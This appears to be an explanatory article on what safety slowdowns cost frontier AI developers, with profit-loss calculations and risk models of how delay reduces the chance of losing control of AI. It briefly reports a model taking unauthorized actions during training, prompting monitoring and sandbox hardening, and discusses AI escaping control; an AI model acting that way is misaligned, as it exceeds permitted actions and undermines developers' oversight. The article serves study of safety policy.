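# What Safety Slowdowns Cost AI Developers, and Which Safety Measures Are Worth Their Cost

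## What a safety slowdown is and what it can cost a developer

In a safety slowdown, a company deliberately delays, pauses or reduces the training, release or internal use of more capable AI models to lower the risk from them. The companies in question develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A developer that slows down loses something, perhaps sales or its lead over a rival. How much it loses depends first on what it delays, and understanding this requires a rough idea of how a model is made and how the developer uses its computers.

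### How a developer uses its compute

Compute is processing time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Developers use some of it for inference, which means running finished models, mostly to serve customers. They use some for capability research, the experiments and training runs that make models more capable. The rest goes to safety research, which aims to get models to do what the developer intends, catch them when they don't, and prevent misuse.

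Anthropic spent about $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to its accounts. Serving customers took at most 27% of that, and training, research and Anthropic's internal use of its own models took at least 66%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which relies partly on the outlet's own estimates. The rest went to free public access. A year earlier, serving customers took up to 44%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference and half to research and training, and that research and training took a larger share in 2024.

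Neither breakdown separates safety research from capability research, and the line between them is hard to draw. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell. Outsiders may eventually get a better view of how developers divide their compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three measures the public could use to track developers.

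Anthropic runs its compute as one shared pool and has told investors that customers want more of it than the company has. So chips that stop training a model could, in principle, start serving customers. Handing the chips back is much harder. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon require a minimum payment whether or not it uses the capacity, and that even its more flexible deal with SpaceXAI requires 90 days' notice. A slowdown of a few weeks would therefore change how Anthropic uses its chips, but its compute bill would stay about the same.

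### From pretraining to internal use

A new model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing and code. Pretraining can last months and use tens of thousands of chips, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei said in an interview covered in The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*.

The developer then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, people or automatic checks score the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, the developer builds practice environments where the model can take actions and observe the results. Staff and outside groups then test the trained model for dangerous behaviour.

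Release means giving customers access to a model. Internal use means the developer runs it for its own work, including building the next model, and this can start before release or happen without one. In 2024, the analysis firm SemiAnalysis claimed that Anthropic had finished training a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, and kept it in-house to generate training data and judge outputs for a smaller one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The claim is unconfirmed. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* recounts the claim and suggests a commercial motive, since large models cost more to run and a developer that can transfer most of the ability into a smaller model has little reason to sell the larger one. A delay for commercial reasons isn't a safety slowdown, even if it looks the same from outside.

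### Four things a developer can delay

A developer can delay the start of a training run. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Such a delay carries over to every later stage unless the developer finds a way to speed up the work.

A slowdown can also interrupt a training run in progress. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic had earlier paused training in some environments while it deployed real-time monitoring and hardened its sandboxes, the sealed-off systems in which models practise. By the time of an interruption, the developer has paid for part of the run, but it can normally resume from a saved copy of the model, so it mostly loses time.

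A developer can also finish a model and withhold it from the public. OpenAI halted the rollout of its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 over safety concerns that its researchers had raised. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* includes the episode in its chronology. By this point, the developer has spent most of the training money but hasn't begun selling the model. But withholding a model needn't slow capability research at all, because the developer's staff may still use it to build its successor.

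Delaying a new model's internal use slows the developer's research, though customers notice nothing at first. Anthropic put off the full internal deployment of one advanced model to allow for more testing and monitoring, and it plans to try a 14-day wait before it uses new advanced models to improve later ones, according to UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*. The loss of research speed from such delays has probably been growing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. METR's researchers attributed much of the difference to help from AI, WPXI reports.

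### The safety tax

The safety tax, or alignment tax, is the usual name for what a developer gives up by building a safer AI system instead of a less safe one. According to markovial and Dakara, contributors to the Alignment Forum's wiki, the term covers developers' time, extra compute and lost performance as well as money. The tax can range from zero, in which case nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe version, to so high that making the system safe would destroy all of its usefulness.

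The reading list in EA Forum's *Alignment tax* goes back to a 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, whose title describes the tax as a delay: *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) In a 2020 talk summarised in the EA Forum entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished two ways of dealing with the tax. One is to get developers to pay it, by persuading them individually or helping groups of them coordinate. The other is to reduce it, by advancing AI methods that are already easier to align or by making existing methods easier to align. A slowdown is a way of paying the tax, because the developer gives up time. It also helps reduce the tax if the developer spends that time on research that makes the next model easier to align.

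Jan Leike, who then led safety work at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned version of the same model. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, including researchers' time, compute, and payment for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned one.

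Leike proposed measuring the performance tax by the extra inference compute that would buy the lost performance back. Suppose the aligned model does as well as the unaligned one only if it produces two answers to every question and keeps the better. Inference then costs twice as much, a tax of 100%. If it needs the best of four answers on a tenth of its tasks, the total is 4 × 10% + 1 × 90% = 130% of the original compute, a tax of 30%. (The original post had 40%; a commenter on the LessWrong copy of Leike's post corrected the sum.)

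For the other two taxes, Leike gave rough figures from OpenAI's early language models. He guessed that developing InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, cost about 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. The alignment work took about nine months the first time and about three once OpenAI could reuse its data and code. These numbers are old, and Leike warned against extrapolating the time savings, because at some point more capable models will need different alignment techniques.

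OpenAI's monitoring of its own models is a more recent case. It adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers, according to Heath (2026) in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, though it doesn't cover all of OpenAI's internal inference. Monitoring is a slightly awkward fit for Leike's scheme because the model's answers may be as good as before, which leaves no lost performance to make up for, but the developer uses extra compute every time the model runs. Axios reported that Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams in 2026, which is a clearer example of a development tax.

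The tax can also be negative. Customers mostly preferred InstructGPT to the raw model, and in OpenAI's tests people on average preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) considers whether safety work might regularly be a net benefit to developers in this way. A positive tax matters more when developers compete. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a market where customers can easily switch suppliers. But he also noted that delay would still be costly for a developer without competitors, since customers willing to pay for the unaligned model are waiting.

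### From taxes to competitiveness

A tax is a difference between two versions of one developer's model. Whether the developer falls behind depends on how its model compares with other developers' systems. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) provides terms for that comparison. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals or better, cost-competitive if it costs no more to build and run, and date-competitive if it arrives sooner or not much later.

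The two schemes line up fairly well, and a six-week delay before pretraining can be placed in both.

| Kind of tax | Kind of competitiveness at stake | What a six-week delay before pretraining adds |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Performance, or cost if the developer buys the performance back with compute | Nothing directly, unless the developer shortens training to keep its release date |
| Development | Cost | The safety work done in those weeks, and any chips left idle |
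| Time to deployment | Date | Up to six weeks |

Read strictly, Leike's definition excludes the delay in the last row, because he counts from when a pretrained model exists and this delay comes before pretraining begins. It still fits the spirit of the definition, since customers wait just as long whichever stage the six weeks fall in.

A safety slowdown makes a developer less competitive only to the extent that its rivals avoid the same delay. If every developer waits six weeks, they all release later but none falls behind the others. If only one developer waits, and its capabilities were three months ahead of its nearest rival's, its lead may shrink by half.

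How much a delay matters depends on the kind of contest, and Kokotajlo's scenarios range widely. In one, the first system to pass a certain level of ability improves so quickly that its owner gains a decisive advantage. A project that finishes 100 days later loses, even if its system is twice as capable and half the price. In another, AI agents take over more and more of the world economy across several decades, and release dates hardly matter compared with quality and price. A six-week delay could lose a developer the whole contest in the first scenario and make almost no difference in the second. Kokotajlo meant these scenarios as illustrations, not as the futures he thought most likely.

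### Private cost, social cost and risk

The costs described so far are costs to the developer. A slowdown's cost to society and the amount of risk it removes are separate questions, though people often conflate the three.

If a customer buys a rival's model because the developer's is delayed, the developer loses the whole sale. The customer loses only the difference in quality between the two models, and the rival gains. But if the delayed model would have helped find a treatment for a disease, most of the loss falls on patients and doesn't appear in the developer's accounts. Neither loss measures how much the delay improved safety, because a developer could give up a great deal of revenue for a delay in which it fixed nothing.

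*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) covers all of these considerations. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead", which is the cost to the developer. He expects AI to bring great benefits in medicine, science and the reduction of poverty, and society goes without some of these while it waits. He argues that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. But he rejects stopping altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

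Those two worries correspond to two kinds of risk. Action risk comes from what the developer's own AI does, such as escaping control or helping someone build a weapon. Inaction risk comes from what others do if the developer holds back. A less careful rival may take the lead, or an attacker may exploit the lack of defences that the developer's model could have supplied. A slowdown that lowers action risk can raise inaction risk.

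The hazard is the rate per month at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet. Adding up the hazard over a period gives the cumulative hazard $H$, and the probability of a catastrophe within that period is $1 - e^{-H}$. For illustration, a hazard of 0.2% a month gives a cumulative hazard of 2.4% over a year and a probability just under 2.4%. The gap between the two widens as the hazard rises. At 5% a month, the cumulative hazard over a year is 60%, but the probability of a catastrophe is about 45%, because each month's hazard applies only if no catastrophe has already occurred.

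Hazards from separate sources add. Suppose a developer's own AI contributes 0.2% a month and everyone else's AI contributes 0.3%. A slowdown halves the developer's part to 0.1%, but rivals respond in a way that raises theirs to 0.35%. The total falls from 0.5% to 0.45% a month, so the rivals' response cancels half of the developer's reduction. If the rivals' part had risen above 0.4%, the slowdown would have made those months more dangerous. The total must also include the months after the delay, when the developer goes ahead with its model and the hazard depends on what it did with the time.

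## Calculating the profit lost to a delay

A developer can estimate what a slowdown would cost by comparing its forecast profits with and without the delay. The calculation is simplest if it assumes that rivals act the same way in both cases. But rivals might use the delay to catch up or pull ahead, so the result is only a starting point.

If rivals don't change their plans, a delay means the developer sells its new model later or for less time. Some of its chips may sit idle, though it may earn money by using others to serve customers. Research on the next model may also slow down if staff have to wait for the delayed one.

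### A shifted or a shortened earning period

Present value is what future money is worth today. It is lower than the face amount because a developer could invest money it already has, and because expected money may never arrive. The discount rate, $r$, is the yearly rate at which present value falls as the wait gets longer, so money due in $t$ years is worth $e^{-rt}$ of its face amount now. At 10% a year, money due in one year is worth about 90% of its face amount today.

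Suppose a delay shifts a model's whole earning period. The model launches later, a better model replaces it later by the same amount, and customers buy just as much in between. The developer gets all of the money, only later. If the delay lasts $\Delta$ years and the model's profits would have had a present value of $V$, the loss is

$$(1 - e^{-r\Delta})\,V,$$

which is close to $r\Delta V$ for a short delay.

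Now suppose the better model arrives on the same date even if the new model is delayed. The delay then shortens the earning period, and the developer loses outright the profit it would have made during the delay. If the delay is as long as the earning period, the developer earns nothing extra from the new model.

In an invented example, a new model would earn $1 billion a month more profit than its predecessor for six months, or about $6 billion in total (discounting within the six months would reduce this by 2.5%). The developer delays the model by 1.5 months and uses a discount rate of 10% a year. If the delay shifts the earning period, the developer loses 1.24% of the extra profit, or about $75 million. If the delay shortens the earning period, the developer loses $1.5 billion, twenty times as much.

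The ratio depends mostly on how long the model would have earned extra profit. For short periods it is roughly $1/(rT)$, where $T$ is the length of the period in years. Six months gives a ratio of 20, and seven weeks gives about 74.

Which result applies depends on what replaces the model. If the developer's own next model replaces it, the delay may well push that model back too, and the whole earning period shifts later. If a rival's model replaces it, the replacement date doesn't change, so the earning period gets shorter.

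### How long a model stays in front

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, a composite measure of language model performance, gives some idea of how quickly new models overtake the leader. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and no model since has led for as long, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The top model has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. A delay of 1.5 months would use up nearly all of a median lead.

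So if customers pay extra mainly for the best model available, the shortened earning period describes the market better, and delays are expensive. But there are reasons to think this description overstates the loss.

Some models lose the top spot to their own developer's next model, as OpenAI's o3 did to o3-pro. The differences can also be small. The best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so 1.5 months of progress adds about 1.75 points, a gap many customers might not notice. The 90% confidence interval for a single model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, is almost five points wide, so some of the 17 changes of lead could be measurement error.

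Developers also keep selling models that aren't the best. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic's models were weaker than usual relative to competitors' in the third quarter of 2026. Its revenue still grew by 47% that quarter, so it evidently didn't need an undisputed lead to grow. But revenue had grown by 144% the quarter before, so quality may have mattered a good deal. The true loss from a delay probably lies between the two results, and closer to the larger one for profit that depends on being in the lead.

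### Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts

Anthropic published its finances in October 2026 in a prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public. The prospectus also discloses a training delay over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). An amended version in November added third-quarter figures. US rules allow a prospectus to include unaudited figures for part of a year, so any of the 2026 figures below may be unaudited.

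OpenAI has postponed its own listing to 2027 and hasn't published comparable accounts. The best available figures come from its audited statement for 2025, which the journalist Ed Zitron made public. The Financial Times verified his reporting, but Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* still treats the figures as reported rather than filed. The figures are also too old to describe OpenAI's position in late 2026.

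| | Revenue | Operating loss | Net loss | Compute and infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $693 million | $80.7 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $567 million | $23.3 billion | Nearly $10 billion |
| OpenAI, 2025 (leaked) | $13.1 billion | $20.9 billion | $60.4 billion | No comparable figure |

Anthropic's net losses are nearly useless for estimating the profit lost to a delay. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) attributes $72.4 billion of the loss for the first half of 2026 to a rise in the value of notes that investors could swap for shares. The notes rose in value because Anthropic did, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss. A delay that lowered Anthropic's valuation would therefore have made its net loss smaller.

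The operating result, which is revenue minus the cost of running the business, is more informative. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, then returned to a loss in the third. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company mainly blamed compute bought under short-term commitments. Third-quarter costs also included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Excluding those charges and stock-based pay, Anthropic made an operating profit of about $850 million a month, a margin of 15%.

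That is an average for the whole company, though, and the calculation needs the extra profit from one new model. Growth gives a rough upper limit. Anthropic's revenue was $5.4 billion higher in the third quarter than in the second, or $1.8 billion a month. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of the year the company kept about 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for serving, marketing and partners' fees. At that rate, the added revenue left about $1.2 billion a month after those costs. The invented $1 billion is therefore plausible if a single model produced most of a quarter's growth. But Anthropic released new model versions, cut prices and added computing capacity in the same period, and its reported revenue doesn't separate their effects.

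A developer's stock market value can also be used to estimate the loss. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, the offer price valued it at about $1.5 trillion, and the first trades at about $2 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. If all the profits behind that value arrived 1.5 months later, the loss at a 10% discount rate would be $19–25 billion. So even the milder formula gives a very large loss when an entire company is delayed. This is surely too high for one model's delay, because Anthropic would keep selling its existing models and part of its value is cash.

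The formula for a shifted earning period also assumes that costs move later along with revenue, but many of Anthropic's costs won't. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that the company has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. Tom's Hardware estimated that the five deals with the largest stated amounts will average $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. Revenue needs to grow to cover those payments, which would still come due if a delay held it back.

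Anthropic could absorb the larger loss in the invented example in the short run. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about a hundred times that loss.

### Idle chips

A pause in training can also leave chips idle. A $35,000 chip written off evenly over four years loses about $24 of book value a day. If 100,000 such chips sit idle for 14 days, the developer loses about $34 million.

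The chips would lose that value even if they were working, so the $34 million stands in for the work they didn't do. It makes sense to add it when the rest of the calculation covers only one model's profits, because idle chips also set back other projects. If the calculation already covers the whole company's profits, adding the $34 million counts the same loss twice.

Real developers' bills are much larger. Josh You of Epoch AI found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to just under $10 billion from July to September 2026, or about $1.5 billion every two weeks. If training, research and internal use still took around two-thirds of that, as they did in the first half of the year, stopping all of them for two weeks would idle about $1 billion of compute. Pausing one training run would idle only part of that.

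Anthropic also could not avoid the cost by cancelling contracts. Its SpaceXAI deal will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and cancelling it requires 90 days' notice, so Anthropic would still owe about $9 billion.

### Moving chips to customers

A delay loses the most profit if it leaves chips idle. Customers are already waiting for capacity, so Anthropic could earn a good deal by using some of its training chips to serve them.

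In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in about $6.80 of revenue for each dollar it spent on serving customers. Marketing and partners' fees took about 19% of the revenue. That leaves about $5.50 for each dollar's worth of chip time, which Anthropic would have to pay for anyway during a training pause. At that rate, using just under a fifth of the example's 100,000 chips to serve customers would recover the $34 million.

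Half of the chips would bring in about $300 million over the 1.5 months. If the delay shifts the model's earning period, that is four times the developer's $75 million loss, so the delay would be profitable overall. If the delay shortens the earning period, the $300 million covers only a fifth of the $1.5 billion loss. In both cases, profit rises at first because the extra revenue arrives during the pause and the loss comes later.

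Redeploying chips from training could also cut costs by replacing some of Anthropic's short-term compute, which costs much more than capacity under its multi-year deals.

But $5.50 is an average, and the next chip may earn less. While customers are waiting for capacity, a developer can sell more at its current prices, but once it has served them, it has to cut prices to sell the rest. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) cites short-run estimates of the price elasticity of demand for language-model output that are just above one. With an elasticity of exactly one, a 10% price cut brings in enough extra sales to leave revenue unchanged. So redeployment raises revenue substantially until the queue is gone and then adds very little, at least in the short run. It's hard to tell how long Anthropic's queue is. Nolan reports that price reductions and contractual discounts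 took about $600 million off its revenue growth between the second and third quarters, which might be a sign of price competition.

Some hardware also suits training better than serving. Anthropic warns investors that it may be left with poorly suited infrastructure if its needs change. The developer keeps the extra revenue only if it lets its research schedule slip. If it later takes chips away from customers to catch up, it loses much of what it gained.

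Over a longer period, the ability to redeploy chips can make delay more expensive. Gan models a developer that eventually finishes capability research. It starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. If all the chips freed by finishing can serve customers, the customers' share rises to 95%, and every month of delay postpones that increase. If none of them can, the share stays at 45%, and delay only makes customers wait longer for the better quality of the finished model. Gan counts services to customers rather than the developer's profit, but a company that sells those services would lose revenue for the same reason. The argument depends on capability research ending, which would happen long after a six-week pause.

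### Slower research on the next model

Claude made more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to Financial Express. Thezvi interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the core of its business plan is to have its models build their successors, and that it expects to lose to rivals if it can't.

A simple calculation shows how far a delay in internal use sets back the next model. Let $s$ be the speed of research with the new model divided by the speed with the old one. If staff wait $\Delta$ days for the new model and carry on with the old one in the meantime, the next model arrives

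$$\Delta\left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right)$$

days late. This is because the staff fall behind by $(s-1)\Delta$ days of work at the old speed, and they make it up at the new, faster speed.

Suppose the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, which is again an invented number. A 14-day wait, the length Anthropic has planned for its new advanced models, then delays the next model by 4.7 days. If that model would earn an extra $1 billion a month and its replacement date is fixed, the developer loses about $150 million. With a speed-up of only 1.1, the next model is 1.3 days late and the loss is about $40 million. Both estimates are for a case where the new model speeds up all of the work. The losses would be smaller if a long training run took the same time with either model.

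If research speed depends only on how capable the developer's current model is, a developer that is five days behind stays five days behind through each new generation of models. But its gap in capability on a given date widens as research speeds up, because five days then bring more progress.

Growing compute then shrinks the delay, because new chips arrive on schedule even if research is late. Gan's model includes both effects. Capability $F$ advances at the rate

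$$\dot{F} = \phi(F)\sqrt{xK},$$

where $K$ is the developer's total compute, $x$ is the share that goes to capability research, and $\phi(F)$ is how productive research is with a model of capability $F$. In Gan's scenario, AI help makes research ten times as productive by the end, compute doubles every six months, and the developer finishes in 18 months.

Halving the research share cuts the pace to $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 71%, of what it would have been at the same capability and date. The developer would finish 7.5 months late if compute didn't grow, but with growth it finishes 4.1 months late because it does more of the work later, when it has more compute.

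The timing of a complete halt matters even more. In the same model, stopping capability research for the first 1.5 months would delay the finish by about half a month, while stopping just before the end would delay it by the full 1.5 months. Gan chose these inputs to illustrate a scenario, and a different relation between compute and research speed would change the results. But whenever compute is growing quickly, an early pause should cause less delay than a late one of the same length, because it gives up less work.

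### What outsiders can't fill in

Published accounts give the compute bill and a rough margin on sales, but not the extra profit from a particular model, which depends on what its predecessor would have earned in the same months. Anthropic's staff can estimate that extra profit from how customers behaved after earlier releases. They can also see how much demand the company is turning away and which chips could serve it. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides to split compute between training, research and serving, so outsiders can only guess how much profit it would recover by redeploying chips.

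The research speed-up from a new model is harder to estimate. The share of code that Claude writes doesn't measure it, because a model could write nearly all of the code while staff still spend most of their time choosing experiments and waiting for results. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, but that estimate includes the effects of several models and other changes, so the speed-up from any one model was probably smaller.

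Nobody inside or outside the company knows when a better model will arrive. The developer can plan its own next release but not a rival's, and in the invented example the rival's release date alone determines whether the developer loses $75 million or $1.5 billion.

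## How much risk a month of delay or a share of compute removes

To judge whether a delay is worth its cost, a developer needs some idea of how much risk it removes. Nobody has measured this, but the economist Li Gan has tried to calculate it in three papers from November 2026, by adding safety research and a risk of catastrophe to the model of capability research described earlier. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates what a month of delay is worth. The other two papers cover where safety compute should come from and what a regulator can promise.

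All three are recent preprints by a single author, who used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the code. Their numbers describe a scenario that rests partly on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The numbers aren't estimates of the risk at any real company.

### Capability, safety knowledge and hazard

The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can do all of a developer's software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability, $F$, rises from 0 to 1 over this period. The catastrophe is a loss of human control over AI, which becomes more likely as AI gets more capable.

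Full speed again means 18 months with 50% of compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. With some other constant research share $x$, the formula in Gan gives a duration in months of

$$T(x) = 12\log_2\left(1 + 1.83\sqrt{\frac{0.5}{x}}\right).$$

For a research share of 25%, this gives 22.1 months, which is the 4.1-month delay mentioned earlier.

Because compute keeps growing, even drastic cuts to the share used for capability research have a limited effect. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes an AI Futures Project example that reserves 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research. This leaves 5% for capability research, a tenth of the full-speed share. The formula gives about 33 months, less than twice as long as at full speed.

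Meanwhile, safety research builds a stock of knowledge, $S$. If safety research gets a share $s$ of compute, the stock grows each month by

$$0.086\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{s}{0.05}}\right).$$

Half of the learning at full speed needs no dedicated compute and might come from studying models the developer has already deployed. Compute for the other half has diminishing returns. Doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up overall learning by about a fifth, and devoting every chip to safety research makes it only 2.7 times as fast as at 5%.

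Capability and safety knowledge together determine the hazard:

$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\dot F\right]e^{-S}.$$

The state hazard, $h(F)$, comes from having a model of capability $F$ in use. It builds up every month because the model has more chances to act against its developer's intentions. The step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It is $k(F)$ per unit of capability gained, so it depends on how far the developer advances and builds up faster when the speed of progress, $\dot F$, is higher.

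Safety knowledge reduces both. A year of safety research at the usual 5% share adds 1.03 to $S$, which multiplies all later hazard by $e^{-1.03}$, or about 0.36.

Slower progress spreads the same training steps over more months. If safety knowledge didn't grow, this would leave total step hazard unchanged and increase total state hazard. But the extra months also let the developer learn more about safety before it reaches each level of capability. A delay reduces total risk only if this added knowledge removes more risk than the extra months add.

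In Gan's scenario, a developer at full speed takes about 15 months to get through the first half of the capability scale and about 3 months to get through the second. Three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in those last 3 months, so for most of the takeoff, much of the hazard is still ahead and new safety knowledge can reduce it.

### The value of a month

Suppose the developer slightly increases its research share. It finishes earlier, and the cumulative hazard $H$ changes. The value of a month is the increase in cumulative hazard per month saved:

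$$V(x) = \frac{H'(x)}{\tau(x)}, \qquad \tau(x) = -T'(x).$$

$V$ is also the reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay, when the developer gets that month by cutting its research share. At a 50% research share, a one-percentage-point change in the share moves the arrival date by 0.11 months. $V$ is then 8.3% a month, so one more month of delay lowers cumulative hazard by about 0.083. At full speed the probability of catastrophe is 75%, and the extra month would lower it to roughly 73%.

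The 8.3% is the net result of two opposing effects. Extra time for safety knowledge to accumulate lowers hazard by 10.8% a month, while longer exposure to dangerous models raises it by 2.6% (the figures don't sum exactly because of rounding).

If safety research produced no knowledge, only the exposure would remain, and $V$ would be negative at every research share in Gan's calibration. $V$ can be negative even when safety research works. If every model were equally dangerous and training new ones carried no extra risk, finishing later would only add months of the same danger. Delay is useful in this model because later models are more dangerous and the developer learns something before building them.

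Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* tests how productive safety research must be for a slowdown in capability research to reduce the hazard, with a safety share of about 15% and research still at 50%. Slowing capability research raises the hazard if safety research is less than about 16% as productive as in the baseline. At a tenth of the baseline productivity, safety research still produces useful knowledge, but the added exposure outweighs it.

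A temporary halt differs slightly from a permanent cut in the research share. Compute keeps growing during the halt, so the developer can move through the dangerous levels faster afterwards. An early halt can therefore lower the hazard even if the developer learns nothing from it.

### When to pause, and what to do with the chips

Gan also calculates how the value of a short pause depends on when it begins. For simplicity, the developer resumes exactly the path it would have followed and makes no use of the extra compute that arrived in the meantime. Each month of pause then lowers cumulative hazard by

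$$mA - w,$$

where $A$ is the hazard still ahead, $m$ is the knowledge gained per month of pause, and $w$ is the state hazard of the current model.

At the start, $A$ is 1.39 and $w$ is only 0.002 a month. If safety research keeps its usual 5% of compute, $m$ is 0.086, and a month of pause lowers cumulative hazard by 0.117. The benefit shrinks as the current model gets more dangerous and less hazard remains ahead. After month 15.9, a pause does more harm than good.

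If the developer moves its paused research chips into safety research, an early month of pausing reduces risk by 0.255, and pausing keeps helping until month 16.7. Moving those chips to customers instead may recover much of the lost profit, but it reduces risk less than half as much. If the developer also moves its safety chips to customers, the formula gives a reduction of only about 0.057.

A year-long pause at the start, with the research chips used for safety work, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. In this scenario, an early pause removes more risk than a late one and delays the finishing date less.

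The best time to start a pause could be later if stronger models make safety research more productive and early findings become outdated. Gan considers a case where productivity triples over the takeoff period and half of the early knowledge loses its value. The best pause then starts at month 9.2 and leaves a 27% probability of catastrophe, compared with 30% for a pause at the start. If only one of these changes happens, the best pause starts at or near the beginning.

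### Where the scenario's numbers come from

The AI Futures Project's worked example appeared in *How to Pace the US Frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026. According to Gan, the example is the source of the 18-month takeoff period and the 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed. It also gives a probability of about 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps that risk.

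Gan treats that regime as a 12-month pause at the start, during which compute stops growing and safety research continues at its usual pace. Gan sets the productivity of safety research at 0.086 a month so that this pause reduces the probability from 75% to 40%. The model therefore provides no independent evidence that delay reduces risk. Gan takes someone's judgment about how much a safety regime would help, assumes that a year-long pause would help equally, and calculates how much risk a single month or a percentage point of compute would then remove.

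Gan chose other inputs without direct evidence, including an even split between state and step hazard. The table shows how some of the assumptions change the value of a month of delay when research has 50% of compute. The last column approximates the fall in the probability of catastrophe by multiplying the fall in cumulative hazard by the probability of avoiding catastrophe at full speed.

| Scenario | Fall in cumulative hazard per month of delay | Fall in probability, percentage points |
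|---|---|---|
| Baseline: 18 months, 75% probability | 8.3% | 2.1 |
| Takeoff period of 36 months | 10.4% | 2.6 |
| Takeoff period of 9 months | 4.6% | 1.2 |
| Full-speed probability of 25% | 1.7% | 1.3 |
| Full-speed probability of 10% | 0.63% | 0.6 |
| Full-speed probability of 5% | 0.31% | 0.3 |

A shorter takeoff period concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so each extra month adds more exposure. This matters because the AI Futures Project's published forecasts of the period's length have medians of 9 to 18 months.

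The starting probability matters even more, and people disagree widely about it. Gan treats 75% as the upper end of a range. In 2022, the forecasting group Samotsvety put the probability of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers have found medians of 5–10%. Those figures aren't quite comparable, because Gan's probability applies to a takeoff at full speed. But someone who starts from 5% would expect a month of delay to remove about a seventh as much risk as in the baseline.

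Gan also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period, for example because a highly capable AI that is still under control can help align its successors. If the final model's state hazard instead continued, and fell only as safety knowledge grew, Gan finds that the full-speed probability would be 99.98%. A modest delay would then barely change the outcome.

These values apply directly to a six-week delay in 2026 only if AI has already automated all of a developer's software engineering. Claude makes most of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase, but that is not full automation, so the real delays probably come before the period that Gan models.

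### Taking safety compute from customers or from research

A developer that wants more compute for safety research can take it from the chips that serve customers or from capability research. Customers then get either less service now or a longer wait for better models.

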